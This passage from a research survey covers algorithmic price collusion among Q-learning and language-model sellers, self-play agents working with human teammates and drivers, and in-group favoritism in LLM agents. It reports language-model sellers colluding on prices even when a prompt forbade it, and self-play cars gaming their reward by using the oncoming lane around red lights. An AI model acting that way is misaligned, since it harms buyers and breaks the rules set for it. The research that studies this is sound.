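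Lopes de Moraes and De Losso acknowledge that a rule that punishes every departure could still deter undercutting, so the more important test is whether undercutting pays. They held one seller's strategy fixed and calculated the best possible strategy against it, which could include repeated price cuts. On average, it earned 17.5 percent more than the strategy the other seller had learned. The sellers thus kept prices high partly because they had never tried the better strategy.

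This conflicts with Calvano and colleagues' finding that in about half of their runs, both sellers were responding optimally at the prices they actually charged. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attribute the difference to Calvano and colleagues' narrower test, which they read as considering only one price change at a time. They also trained their own sellers differently, for a fixed two million periods with regular restarts. In five pairs trained until their behavior was stable, the available gain was still 10.4 percent, but five pairs are too few to settle the matter.

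Simulations in Werner's *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) suggest that Q-learners can learn strategies that actually deter undercutting if the task is small enough and they explore enough. Werner's market has only six prices, so two sellers have 36 pairs of prices to learn about, compared with 225 in Calvano and colleagues' standard runs, and exploration in the main version fades 400 times more slowly. In 81.4 percent of runs with two sellers, the learned strategies made undercutting unprofitable. However, the 2025 review describes Q-learners that did not collude at all when they explored enough.

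### A new partner

If firms trained their pricing programs separately, the programs would compete in the market without having played each other before. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, tested this situation in a version of Calvano and colleagues' market with 20 prices. They trained many pairs of sellers that differed only in their random starting point, froze the strategies and paired sellers from different runs. Profit gains had averaged between 0.70 and 0.87 in training, depending on production costs. With new partners, profits fell to about the competitive level and stayed there however long the frozen sellers played.

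Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found a similar drop on a scale based on prices instead of profits, from 0.67 with the training partner to 0.13 across 2,000 new pairings. The drop was just as large when both sellers came from pairs that had settled on the same price. Two such sellers could keep charging that price if they started there, but from other starting prices their responses do not lead back to it.

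This gap between partners and strangers arises because sellers trained together share a convention about how to respond to each price. It looks like favoritism, but a seller cannot prefer its training partner as such, because it sees only prices and not who is charging them. When sellers from different pairs meet, their conventions clash, as those of the separately trained Diplomacy agents did. The clash helped the majority in Diplomacy, but here it hurts both sellers and benefits buyers.

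The protection for buyers may not last if the programs keep learning. When Calvano and colleagues re-paired their sellers with learning switched on, the profit gain dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20, then recovered to somewhat below its old level. The recovery took less than a tenth of the original training time, but that is still tens of thousands of periods. Eschenbaum and colleagues also saw collusion return with further learning, but considered the process too slow for a real market.

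Eschenbaum and colleagues found one change that kept prices high when sellers met a new partner, without further learning. If each seller could see only its own last price, profits with strangers were almost the same as in training, although they were high only in versions of the market with higher production costs. They conclude that firms might collude by coordinating how they design their programs. But these high prices are not collusive in the strict sense, because a seller cannot punish a rival's price cut that it cannot see.

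An agent can also do worse with a partner that learns differently than with a stranger that learns the same way. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, describes a test in which a faster-learning neural network exploited a Q-learner instead of colluding with it.

### Humans among the sellers

Werner then placed trained sellers in markets with people. In each round, 60 simulated consumers buy one unit each from the cheapest seller, provided the price is at most 4. Sellers tied for the lowest price split the sales equally, and production costs nothing. The competitive price is 1 and the monopoly price is 4.

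Of the 313 participants, 218 set prices and the other 95 received the algorithms' profits. Undercutting an algorithm therefore took money from a person, as it would in a market with only humans. Participants knew which sellers were algorithms but not how the algorithms had learned. They played three games of 25, 17 and 11 rounds, with different people each time. The algorithms had trained only with other algorithms and no longer learned. The table shows the average market price, with humans as all the remaining sellers.

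| | No algorithm | One algorithm | Two algorithms | Three algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sellers | 2.48 | 2.61 | 3.97 | – |
| Three sellers | 1.86 | 1.32 | 2.48 | 2.26 |

Two algorithms colluded almost perfectly, but an algorithm paired with a human colluded no more than two humans did. Among three sellers, the algorithms' advantage over humans disappeared with practice, and markets with three humans averaged 2.40 by the third game. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a simpler setting, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) found in *Algorithmic Cooperation* that Q-learners tended to cooperate less than people, particularly when cooperation was risky.

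The algorithm Werner chose for the mixed markets charges 4 if every seller charged 4 in the last round or every seller charged 1. Otherwise it charges 1. It applies this rule to humans and copies of itself alike, so a human who always charges 4 can join the collusion on equal terms. In the third game, an estimated 61 percent of humans facing one algorithm did so, as did 48 percent of those facing two.

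But the rule also allows a human to exploit the algorithm. Once everyone has charged 1, the algorithm returns to 4. A human who then charges 3 takes the whole market and earns 3 × 60 = 180. The algorithm punishes this by charging 1 in the next round. If the human also charges 1, they share the market and the cycle starts again.

| Human's average profit per round | Against one algorithm | Against two algorithms |
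|---|---|---|
| Always charges 4 | 120 | 80 |
| Alternates between 3 and 1 | (180 + 30)/2 = 105 | (180 + 20)/2 = 100 |

A human competing with one algorithm earns more by colluding with it, but a human competing with two earns more by exploiting them. An estimated 29 percent of participants used the exploiting strategy in each case, even though it was less profitable against one algorithm. Training the algorithms to collude with one another had left them open to exploitation by someone who played differently.

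Markets with two humans and one algorithm had the lowest prices. To bring the algorithm back to a price of 4, both humans had to charge 1 in the same round, and then both had to charge 4 to keep it there. Most groups never managed this and stayed at the competitive price. The algorithm's rigid rule made cooperation between the humans harder, although it did not single them out.

A different rule, tit-for-tat, can help humans collude. In *Hybrid collusion*, Normann and Sternberg (2023) put an algorithm that plays tit-for-tat in markets with two humans and found more collusion than among three humans. The firm with the algorithm earned significantly less than its human rivals. With four sellers the algorithm made no significant difference, and neither did telling people whether one was present. But people may refuse to collude through an algorithm. In one version of the experiment in *Delegate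 Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), participants could hand their pricing to a collusive self-learning program. In the other, they received its recommendations and could override them. Prices were lower in both versions than without an algorithm.

Algorithms did not join forces to drive out a human seller in any of these experiments. The humans who colluded shared the gains, and some took more than their share. Buyers would have borne the cost, but they were simulated, so the experiments do not show how human buyers would respond.

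### Language models as sellers

Fish and colleagues (2024) placed two copies of the language model GPT-4 in Calvano and colleagues' market and instructed them to maximize long-run profit. Prices rose above the competitive level within a few dozen periods, not hundreds of thousands. The wording of the prompt mattered a great deal. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reports that one version emphasized avoiding actions that undermine profitability, while another mentioned that undercutting a competitor can increase sales.

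In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested whether such sellers need copies of themselves as partners to collude. Four sellers, each run by the cheapest current model from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or DeepSeek, set prices for 200 periods without communicating. Each saw the last 20 periods and its own short notes. Markets with four Claude models captured 79 percent of the possible gain from collusion, compared with 72 percent for Gemini and 24 percent for DeepSeek. GPT markets captured none of it because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and never settled.

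Overall, mixed markets, with either two models in two seats each or all four models in one seat each, were no less collusive than markets of copies. Only the four-model market was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. So these sellers, unlike separately trained Q-learners, did not depend on a convention they shared only with copies of themselves. This may be because language models bring general pricing habits to any market, whereas Q-learners start with none. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), whose work Lee summarizes, likewise found that pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

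The gains in Lee's mixed markets were unequal, however. Gemini opened with the highest prices, and others settled a few cents below it and took more of the sales. Once the market had settled, Gemini responded to only about one in five new undercuts. DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. By charging slightly less, sellers can thus exploit a rival that keeps the price high, whether or not any seller favors copies of itself.

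*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) tested language-model sellers in auctions where both buyers and sellers name prices. The sellers colluded more when they could message one another, but often earned less overall. Language models can also write pricing rules instead of setting each price. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026) gave models and human participants the same set of rules to choose from, and the model GLM-5, with reasoning mode on, reached higher prices than any group of humans. Telling models not to collude may not be enough, since Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that a prohibition in the prompt did not reduce collusion, while external enforcement did.

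## Self-play agents with human teammates and in human traffic

In the mixed markets and in Diplomacy, humans and trained agents were rivals, so either side could gain from the other's mistakes. When they share a team or a road, a misunderstanding usually hurts both. Researchers have taken agents that never encountered a human in training and tested them as teammates in a video game, cooks in a shared kitchen and drivers in simulated traffic.

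### Capture the Flag

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained agents on a version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams each guard a flag. A team scores when one of its players carries the other team's flag home while its own flag is still there. A player tagged by an opponent drops any flag they are carrying and is sent back to their own base. The team that has scored more after five minutes wins.

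The researchers trained 30 agents together for about 450,000 games. For each game, the program drew four agents of similar skill and split them at random into two teams, so an agent's teammate in one game could be its opponent in the next. The map also changed from game to game. Each agent learned from its own table of rewards for 13 events, such as picking up a flag or being tagged. Weaker agents regularly copied the networks and reward tables of stronger ones.

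Forty people with experience of similar games then joined a tournament. Each played seven games in teams drawn at random from humans and agents. They did not know which players were agents and could not communicate. Two agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than two humans. Humans beat a pair of agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and their estimated chance of winning was then 5 percent. Participants rated the agents as more collaborative than the human players, according to a later summary, *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019).

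Jaderberg and colleagues take the wins by mixed teams as a sign that the agents can cooperate with unfamiliar teammates. But their own rating system predicts the same result from individual skill. It adds up the ratings of a team's members. If the two totals are A and B, the first team wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)).

A 5 percent chance means odds of 1 to 19. Under this formula, replacing the remaining agent with a second human of the same skill multiplies the odds by 1/19 again, so two humans would beat two agents about once in 362 games. We would therefore expect to see only mixed teams beat two agents, whether or not the agents cooperated with their human teammates. The participants' ratings are more direct evidence of cooperation, although a teammate may seem collaborative simply because it captures many flags.

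The agents' skill came only partly from fast reactions. They responded to a new opponent in 258 milliseconds, compared with 559 for humans, and hit with 80 percent of their tags, compared with 48 percent. Jaderberg and colleagues later trained agents that saw everything 267 milliseconds late, and strong human players still won only 21 percent of games against them.

Humans could exploit the agents' habits if they had time to study them. Two professional game testers practiced on one fixed map, learned which routes the agents preferred, and after six hours won consistently by avoiding them. When the map changed every game, the testers won only 25 percent of the time.

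The Capture the Flag agents played most like humans after about 200,000 games, soon after they had surpassed strong human players. Further training made them stronger but less like humans. For example, they largely stopped following their teammates, which Jaderberg and colleagues attribute to learning a better division of labor. Self-play also made the hybrid Diplomacy agent play less like humans, which lowered its scores among human-like opponents. In Capture the Flag, playing less like humans did no visible harm, probably because a skilled player can capture many flags without help.

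In the tournament, agents that had trained together still tagged each other when they were on opposing teams, and they won games alongside human teammates.

### Overcooked

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, suspected that humans and agents had done well together in such games because the agents were individually skilled, so they built a simplified version of Overcooked in which players depend more on each other. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup on a plate and serve it. Both get 20 points for each soup, and a game lasts 400 steps.

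Two small games illustrate why a human partner can be harder for an agent to handle than a human opponent. In the competitive game, the agent assumes that the human will play perfectly and expects 3 points, but it gets 7 if the human makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, the agent makes the same assumption and expects 8 points, but a mistake by the human leaves both with 1.

To test this, Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between humans in each of five kitchens. They split the recordings in half and trained a network on each half to imitate the players. Some of the agents trained with one network as their partner, and the other network took the place of a human in the tests.

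Agents trained by self-play scored very well with their copies but far worse with the stand-in. They struggled to match a network that imitated people. Some of this loss was unavoidable, because the stand-in was a worse cook than a copy of the agent. To find out how much, the researchers trained another agent directly with the stand-in. That agent also scored less than two self-play agents together, but significantly more than a self-play agent paired with the stand-in. The rest of the loss therefore came from the self-play agents' failure to adapt. An agent that had trained with the other imitation network avoided much of that loss. Training in a population instead of by pure self-play did not help.

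A typical failure begins when one soup is ready to serve and another pot still needs an onion. The agent is better placed to get a plate and serve the soup, and the human to fetch the onion. If the human goes for a plate instead, an agent that expects a perfect partner keeps going for one too, and nobody fetches the onion. A planner that computed nearly optimal joint plans had the same trouble with the human stand-in, so the cause was the assumption of a perfect partner, not the learning method.

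Carroll and colleagues found a weaker version of the same pattern when the agents played with real people. The agent trained with an imitation network outscored the self-play and population agents in most kitchens, significantly in some.

### Training with varied partners

Collecting human games for every task is expensive, so other researchers have tried to prepare agents for humans without human data. Strouse and colleagues introduced Fictitious Co-Play in 2021. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) explain in *ConventionPlay* that the method first trains several agents by self-play and saves copies of them at different stages. It then trains a new agent with all of these copies as partners. Early copies are less skilled than late ones, and agents from separate runs follow different conventions. To score well with all of them, the new agent has to work out what its partner is doing and adjust.

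But the agent prepares only for the kinds of partners in its training pool. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where cooks can make onion or tomato soup, but tomato soup takes many more steps. Partners trained for a high score therefore all use onions. A human who dislikes onions may still make tomato soup, and an agent trained by Fictitious Co-Play then ruins it. The agent loses points too, so it is misunderstanding the human's plan rather than working against the human. To fix this, the paper adds partners to the pool whose preferences lower the score.

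Sriraman and colleagues point out another weakness. Each partner in the pool sticks to one convention, so the new agent learns always to follow, even when its partner could have switched to something better. Suppose the robots in the earlier example now earn one point for each of the ten crates they carry through the left door and two for each they carry through the right. If the partner starts with the left door, an agent that follows earns 10 points.

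An agent could instead insist on the right door for the first two crates. If the partner can adapt and switches after the first failure, the other nine crates earn 18 points. If the partner knows only the left door, the agent loses two crates and earns 8. When p is the probability that the partner can adapt, insisting pays if

18p + 8(1 − p) > 10,

which means that p must be above 1/5. ConventionPlay trains agents to make such attempts by giving them partners that each know a different subset of the conventions. These agents outperformed earlier methods at finding the best convention a partner could follow, but their partners were other trained agents.

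Studies with people suggest that variety in training helps agents work with human teammates. Sarkar and colleagues trained an agent on deliberately different conventions and tested it with humans in one Overcooked kitchen. It was the only agent to beat 3.25, the participants' average score with an expert human partner. The convention that ordinary self-play finds suited only about half of the situations where the conventions called for different moves.

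In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), 73 people each played with agents trained by six methods, including Fictitious Co-Play and Sarkar and colleagues' method. A new method that varies both the kitchens and the partners did best. An agent can become a good partner for humans without playing with any during training, if that training is varied enough.

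### Removing arbitrary conventions

A different approach is to keep agents from forming conventions that a stranger could not guess. The method Other-Play, which Hu and colleagues introduced together with the game of ten identical levers, does this by relabeling the game at random for each player during training. A symmetry is a relabeling that changes nothing about the rules or rewards, such as swapping two identical levers. If J is the score of two policies playing together, ordinary self-play looks for the policy π with the highest J(π, π). Other-Play looks for the policy with the highest

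average over all symmetries φ of J(π, φ(π)),

where φ(π) is the same policy in a relabeled game.

If the game has an eleventh lever in a different color that is worth 0.9 points instead of 1, self-play agents still settle on one of the ten identical levers, because a match there earns more. Other-Play shuffles the identical levers separately for each player. Two players who each choose one of these levers then match only a tenth of the time, while two who choose the odd lever always match and earn 0.9. Agents in every training run therefore learn to choose the odd lever, so agents from separate runs can coordinate without having played together before.

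Other-Play cannot help agents coordinate if no option stands out. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, show this with a game in which two agents must pick the same one of five equivalent cards. Other-Play stops each training run from settling on, say, the green card, but gives the agents no other way to agree. They therefore let each agent see which part of the image its partner's network was focusing on, much as people follow each other's gaze. This improved coordination between separately trained agents in the card game and in two more complex games. Human partners have no such network to read, so a team of humans and agents would need a substitute such as eye tracking.

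Researchers usually test Other-Play by pairing separate runs of one program, but two companies would each write their own. Wolski and colleagues simulated this by varying details such as the network design and the learning settings. In the card game Yokai, the 11 versions that played well enough averaged 4.89 points with other runs of the same version and 4.85 with runs of different versions, a difference well within the margin of error. For this game at least, agents that share only a training method can work together about as well as agents that share a program.

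Humans do not learn by Other-Play, however, and they bring conventions of their own. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, measured the conventions of humans and agents on one scale in Hanabi. Players of this game cannot see their own cards and depend on hints from their partners. From the literal content of the hints and the visible cards, one can calculate the exact probability that a play will fail. Players who read more into a hint fail less often than this. The "convention gap" is

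average predicted failure rate − actual failure rate.

If 100 plays each have a 40 percent chance of failing and only 15 fail, the gap is 25 percentage points.

The agents came from a five-level training method. The first level learns to take hints literally, and each later level learns to interpret hints as if the previous level had given them. The gap rose from 1.6 points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5. Humans had a gap of 26.2 points in 425 games from a website. They averaged 18.5 points a game and level 5 averaged 24.2, so a larger gap does not mean better play.

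Most of the human advantage came from a few rare situations, especially hints about one card that are meant to point to another. After color hints of this kind, the gap was 61 points for humans and 14 for level 5. An agent that had never learned this convention would probably misread a human partner's hint. But these players belong to a community that teaches its conventions, and a casual player might misread the hint too.

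Fukushima and Puphal also blocked the agents from making plays that relied on certain conventions. Blocking the conventions one at a time lowered scores only slightly, because the agents could convey much of the same meaning in other ways. After subtracting the loss from blocking equally frequent plays at random, the separate losses added up to 0.77 points, but the loss from blocking the same conventions together was 1.84 points. A newcomer who lacks several conventions may therefore do much worse than one would expect from the separate losses.

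### Self-play in traffic

Driving also depends on conventions, such as who goes first at a narrow gap. In 2025, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues presented Gigaflow, a system that learned to drive by self-play without human examples. It trained for 1.6 billion simulated kilometers, according to *TerraTransfer* (2026). *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) reports that, in a long test where self-play agents drove all the cars, Gigaflow drove more than 3 million simulated kilometers between incidents in which a car crashed or left the road. It also scored between 92 and 99 out of 100 on three benchmarks where it shared the road with a simulator's own cars, so it could drive well among cars that were not copies of itself.

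Sisask and colleagues tried a similar method on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and scored no higher than 30 on the same benchmarks. Most of the failures they analyzed had little to do with other drivers. The car often took a wrong turn, and sometimes used the oncoming lane to get around a red light without a penalty. Its rate of collisions with other vehicles was broadly similar to Gigaflow's. One failure of coordination occurred when the car pulled out to pass another vehicle and met oncoming traffic. Both drivers braked in time, but then neither made way.

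The agents also learned to stop at stop signs mainly when another car was coming, because nothing in their training rewarded stopping at one. In 62 percent of the 117 violations the researchers watched, the agent had nobody to yield to. In another 24 percent it yielded in the wrong place, and in 14 percent it caused a dangerous situation. This rule might work among copies that all follow it, but a human driver who expects every car to stop could misjudge what the agent will do.

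*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) tested how self-play drivers cope with human driving by placing each agent among cars that replayed recorded human trips. During training, the agents earned a point for reaching their destination and lost one for crashing or leaving the road. Some were also penalized for driving differently from a network that imitated human drivers. The table shows the share of test drives with a collision.

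| Human driving used in training | Any collision, among copies | Any collision, among recorded humans | Agent at fault, among recorded humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| 10 minutes | 1.0% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| 3 hours | 0.2% | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| 30 hours | 0.0% | 1.4% | 0.8% |

Recorded cars cannot brake or swerve, and some run into the agent from behind, so the rise in collisions from the first column to the second does not measure a clash of conventions. Comparing agents within the last column is fairer, since they all faced the same recordings. Agents given half an hour of human driving data caused two thirds fewer collisions than agents without it, which tended to drive aggressively and squeeze through narrow gaps where the others waited.

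The penalty uses the same Kullback–Leibler divergence that kept Diplodocus's predictions close to human play, but with the agent and the imitation network in the opposite order. It therefore becomes large when the agent rarely or never does something that humans often do. If humans wait at half of all narrow gaps and drive through the other half, an agent that always drives through would have an infinite penalty. In Diplodocus's order, the penalty would be only log 2, or about 0.69.

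### Why separately trained drivers understand one another

In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, agents that had moved from Boston to Singapore, where cars drive on the other side of the road, reached their destinations in up to 94.3 percent of tests. The figure was the same whether the other cars were driven by copies of the same agent or by agents from different training runs.

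The paper attributes this to the agents all starting as imitations of human drivers in the first city. They were also penalized for moving away from that behavior, with a penalty similar to the one Cornelisse and colleagues used. Agents trained in Singapore without this starting point reached their destinations 99 percent of the time when driving among copies of themselves, but they drove less like humans.

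Roads may also prevent private conventions. Lanes and right-of-way rules settle many choices that would otherwise be arbitrary, as an odd-colored lever does. An unsure driver can usually slow down, which is safe with most partners, but a player who picks the wrong lever cannot correct the mistake. Gigaflow and the Tartu agents also met varied drivers, because the training program gave each car its own mix of rewards. Some cars put avoiding a crash above almost everything else, while others put more weight on staying in their lane. The agents that moved between cities act only on what they currently observe, so they could not remember a sequence of signals like the taps in the crate example.

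Nobody has separated these causes. In Cornelisse and colleagues' experiments, agents trained without human data caused more collisions than agents trained with it on the same roads, which suggests that roads alone are not enough to make self-play drivers compatible with humans. Comparing agents from separate runs that had no human starting point would show whether those agents are at least compatible with one another.

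Getting along with other trained agents also does not guarantee success with humans. The trained drivers that had changed cities reached their destinations less often when the surrounding cars replayed recorded human trips. The paper suggests that the trained drivers sometimes merged assuming others would make room, which recorded cars never do. Live drivers might have let them in or objected to being cut off.

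### Poor coordination or disfavor

In Overcooked, when a human fetches a plate but the agent expects an onion, the agent scores lower than it would with a copy of itself, so a low joint score is not evidence of in-group favoritism. Both cooks also earn the same points, so an agent that spoiled a human's work would lose as much as the human.

Carroll and colleagues used a neural network as a stand-in for a human, and self-play agents did badly with it. Since this partner was not human, the agents' difficulty came from how it played. The driving agents also could not tell directly which cars had human drivers, because they observe a car's position, size and speed but not who is driving it.

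Poor coordination can still put humans at a lasting disadvantage when each side has its own reward. Suppose self-play drivers learn that whoever reaches a narrow gap slightly later will brake hard. Among copies, every driver brakes about equally often, so nobody loses out overall. But if cautious humans brake even when they arrive first, the agents save time at the humans' expense at every such meeting, even though they follow the same rule with everyone.

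None of these studies let a self-play agent choose between a copy and a human when both would earn it the same reward. The Capture the Flag tournament came closest, because the same agents played with both kinds of teammates, but wins and captures also depend on the teammates' skill. Köster and colleagues' choice between two motionless partners could be adapted to test this. The human would first have to learn the agent's conventions well enough to earn it as much as a copy does, and the agent would need some way to tell the two apart. If agents from many training runs still chose the copy, the experimenter could check whether the bias faded after additional rewarding games with humans, as it did when the red and blue agents had more contact.

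## Language-model agents, arbitrary groups and humans

The self-play agents that struggled with human cooks and drivers had never seen a person play. Language models, by contrast, first learn to predict human text, which contains many examples of groups favoring their own members, and developers then tune most of them to follow instructions. Researchers sorted such models into arbitrary groups by naming the groups in a prompt, then recorded what the models did. They did not train the models by competitive self-play, so any favoritism may come from human writing, just as language models acting as sellers may bring general pricing habits to a market.

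Language models pick up in-group favoritism from text. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, had 77 models complete sentences that began with words such as "We are." Nearly all base models, which have only learned to predict text, favored the in-group and disparaged the out-group. Only some of the tuned models did so, which suggests that tuning can weaken the bias. Completing a sentence doesn't affect a partner, but later experiments gave the models points to hand out.

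### Labels with and without a cost

Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, tries to separate the effect of a group's name from the effect of what its members do. Each society has eight agents in two arbitrarily named groups, such as Blue and Gold, and the program reshuffles the names for every society. In each of ten rounds, every agent divides ten points between one member of its own group and one member of the other. By the end, each agent has a log of about thirty events that records who gave what to whom and everyone's group.

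Each agent then makes a series of separate decisions about two candidates, one from its own group (the insider) and one from the other group (the outsider). In the costless version, the prompt tells the agent that it will receive nothing no matter what it decides. In the costly version, it may keep some or all of the points. Favoritism is the number of points the insider gets minus the number the outsider gets.

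Suppose an agent in the costly version gives each candidate 2 points when it sees neither labels nor a log. With labels alone, it gives the insider 3 and the outsider 1. With labels and a log, it gives them 8 and 1. Its favoritism in the three cases is 0, 2 and 7, so the label effect is 2 − 0 = 2 and the history effect is 7 − 2 = 5.

Chen ran the experiment on fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models. The table shows the average effects for eight of them.

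| Model | Label effect, costless | Label effect, costly | History effect, costless | History effect, costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.55 | 0.31 | −1.26 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 0.42 | 3.77 |
| o3 | 4.46 | 1.27 | 5.29 | 7.21 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 0.43 | 7.75 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 1.91 | 4.45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
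| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

When agents could not keep points for themselves, GPT-5.6 Terra gave almost everything to the insider based on a meaningless name alone, so history could barely increase its favoritism. Twelve of the fifteen OpenAI models had a label effect above 3 points in this version. When agents could keep points, the median label effect for these twelve fell from about 6 points to about 2, and history became the main source of favoritism. The last three models in the table split their points evenly in both versions.

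The prompt seems to cause much of the favoritism that agents show when they have no points of their own at stake. In one test, more than half of the splits gave all ten points to one candidate. Deleting the sentence that told agents they would receive nothing cut that share to a quarter, and letting agents keep points cut it to zero. Chen concludes that choosing between two groups with nothing at stake encourages a model to act out its group membership.

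Favoritism measured in points also depends on how generous the agents are. In the costly version, agents kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their ten points when they had no history, but nearly all models kept less than 3 when they had one. An agent that keeps seven points and gives three to the insider has a favoritism of 3. If it later gives the insider all ten, its favoritism is 10, although the outsider got nothing either time. In the test of the prompt's wording, agents that could keep points kept about four, and the label effect was about 2.6 points, or 43 percent of what they gave away. The label therefore lost less of its influence than the drop from 6 points to 2 suggests.

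The sacrifice is also only described in the prompt. A self-play agent's score determines what it learns, but these models learned nothing from the points they kept. The task shows how a model acts when told that a choice means giving up points, which is more informative than a choice with no stated sacrifice but still differs from a choice with a real one.

### What the agents learn from watching

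The history effect grew as the agents played more rounds. GPT-5.6 Terra reached its maximum after two rounds, while GPT-4.1 and o3 were still becoming more biased after ten. The effect also extended to strangers. Chen introduced two newcomers in one line, giving their groups and stating that neither had interacted with anyone. On GPT-4.1 mini, the history added 3.5 points of favoritism toward the newcomer from the agent's own group.

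Agents continued to favor insiders when the prompt hid the labels, but the log still named each partner, so the agents could recognize them. This favoritism therefore doesn't by itself show a lasting attachment to the group. When Chen hid the labels and renamed the candidates, favoritism fell to about zero on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models.

To find out what in the log influenced the agents, Chen replaced it with four invented histories. In the first, each group favored itself. In the second, everyone split points evenly, and in the third, the agent's own group favored the other one. In the fourth, each group favored itself, but the insider candidate had given the agent no more than 2 points each time, while the outsider candidate had given it at least 8. The table shows favoritism in the costly task with labels hidden.

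| Model | Each group favors itself | Everyone splits evenly | Own group favors the other | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.42 | 0.76 | −6.44 | −1.62 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 | −4.80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

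All eighteen models favored the outsider after watching their own group do so. A preference for insiders as such would not reverse this way, so Chen describes the favoritism as conformity, meaning that agents copy how they have seen their group behave.

GPT-6 Astra is the clearest example of an agent conforming to how others give. In the live societies it split its points evenly in 590 of 592 decisions, so it appeared to have no bias. But after an invented history in which each group favored itself, it favored insiders by 5.6 points. The effect was 5.0 points when the history contained only what others had given, and 0.2 points when it contained only Astra's own past gifts. Societies of Astra agents stayed fair because every agent started with an even split, and that was all the others ever saw. Claude Opus 5.5 copied generosity toward the other group but barely copied favoritism toward its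 own.

Some of this may be repayment rather than conformity. In a history where each group favors itself, insiders have usually given the agent more, so an agent that only returns favors would make similar choices. The agent's treatment of the two newcomers is better evidence for conformity, since they had never given it anything. Most models other than Astra also favored insiders when they saw only their own past gifts. They had no favors to return, but they may just have been staying consistent with those gifts.

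### Group or individual

The last column of the table covers cases where a person's record contradicts their group. The eleven stronger OpenAI models gave more to the generous outsider, while the four smallest still favored the stingy insider. Visible labels shifted some models toward the insider. GPT-4.1, for example, went from favoring the outsider by 1.6 points to favoring the insider by 0.5. These models had an easier task than the reinforcement learners in the boat race, because the log recorded in words who had given what.

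Chen also looked for signs of loyalty. In societies with a rich, a middling and a poor group, agents received 2,304 offers to change groups for free and keep their wealth. Eight of the fifteen OpenAI models never accepted, and six others accepted at most a tenth of the time. The agents mostly explained that their group had treated them well. When the program moved agents to another group anyway, 14 of the 15 models favored strangers with the new group's label over strangers with the old one. So although the agents were reluctant to leave their group, they did not go on favoring everyone in it after they were moved.

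Agents did leave groups that mistreated them. In a version with three groups, two members of an agent's group mistreated it for five rounds while the others went along. On 14 of 15 models, at least 92 percent of such agents gave up 3 of their 10 points to leave. When agents could not leave, favoritism recovered most if the rest of the group publicly reprimanded the offenders. On GPT-5.6 Terra, it had returned to 9.3 points by round 30, compared with 6.9 if the offenders gave the points back, 6.1 if they apologized and 2.3 if nobody did anything. Conformity would explain this, since a reprimand shows how the group as a whole behaves. However, Chen had also predicted that agents would treat their whole group better after one member won a prize and shared it, and they did not.

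The size of these effects depends on the prompt's wording. When Chen rewrote the costly task in plain prose, the history effect on GPT-4.1 mini fell from 3.77 points to −0.10. Nine stronger models showed a history effect of more than 2 points under all four wordings, so the conclusion is best supported for them.

### Favoritism over 500 turns

In *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, Lee (2026) let agents interact for longer and measured how much they came to trust one another. Each simulation has twenty agents, split evenly between two groups called Kappa and Tilon. On each turn, one agent meets a random partner and chooses to compliment it, cooperate with it, offer it an alliance, criticize it, gossip or do nothing in particular. A fixed rule then updates the agents' trust in each other, which starts at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A compliment, for example,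 adds 0.15. The agents see their own trust scores on later turns, so early choices can influence later ones.

A simulation lasts 500 turns, but only one agent acts per turn, so each agent acts about 25 times. That is not much more experience than Chen's agents got from making twenty gifts each over ten rounds.

The table shows average trust in insiders minus average trust in outsiders at the end. In the last column, an agent could cooperate or offer an alliance only twice in every ten of its own turns.

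| Model | Labels hidden | Labels visible | Labels visible, limited cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | −0.003 | 0.100 | 0.062 |
| Falcon 3 | −0.002 | 0.046 | 0.043 |
| Mistral NeMo | −0.003 | 0.038 | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 | −0.002 | 0.033 | 0.009 |
| Gemma 2 | −0.006 | 0.033 | 0.031 |
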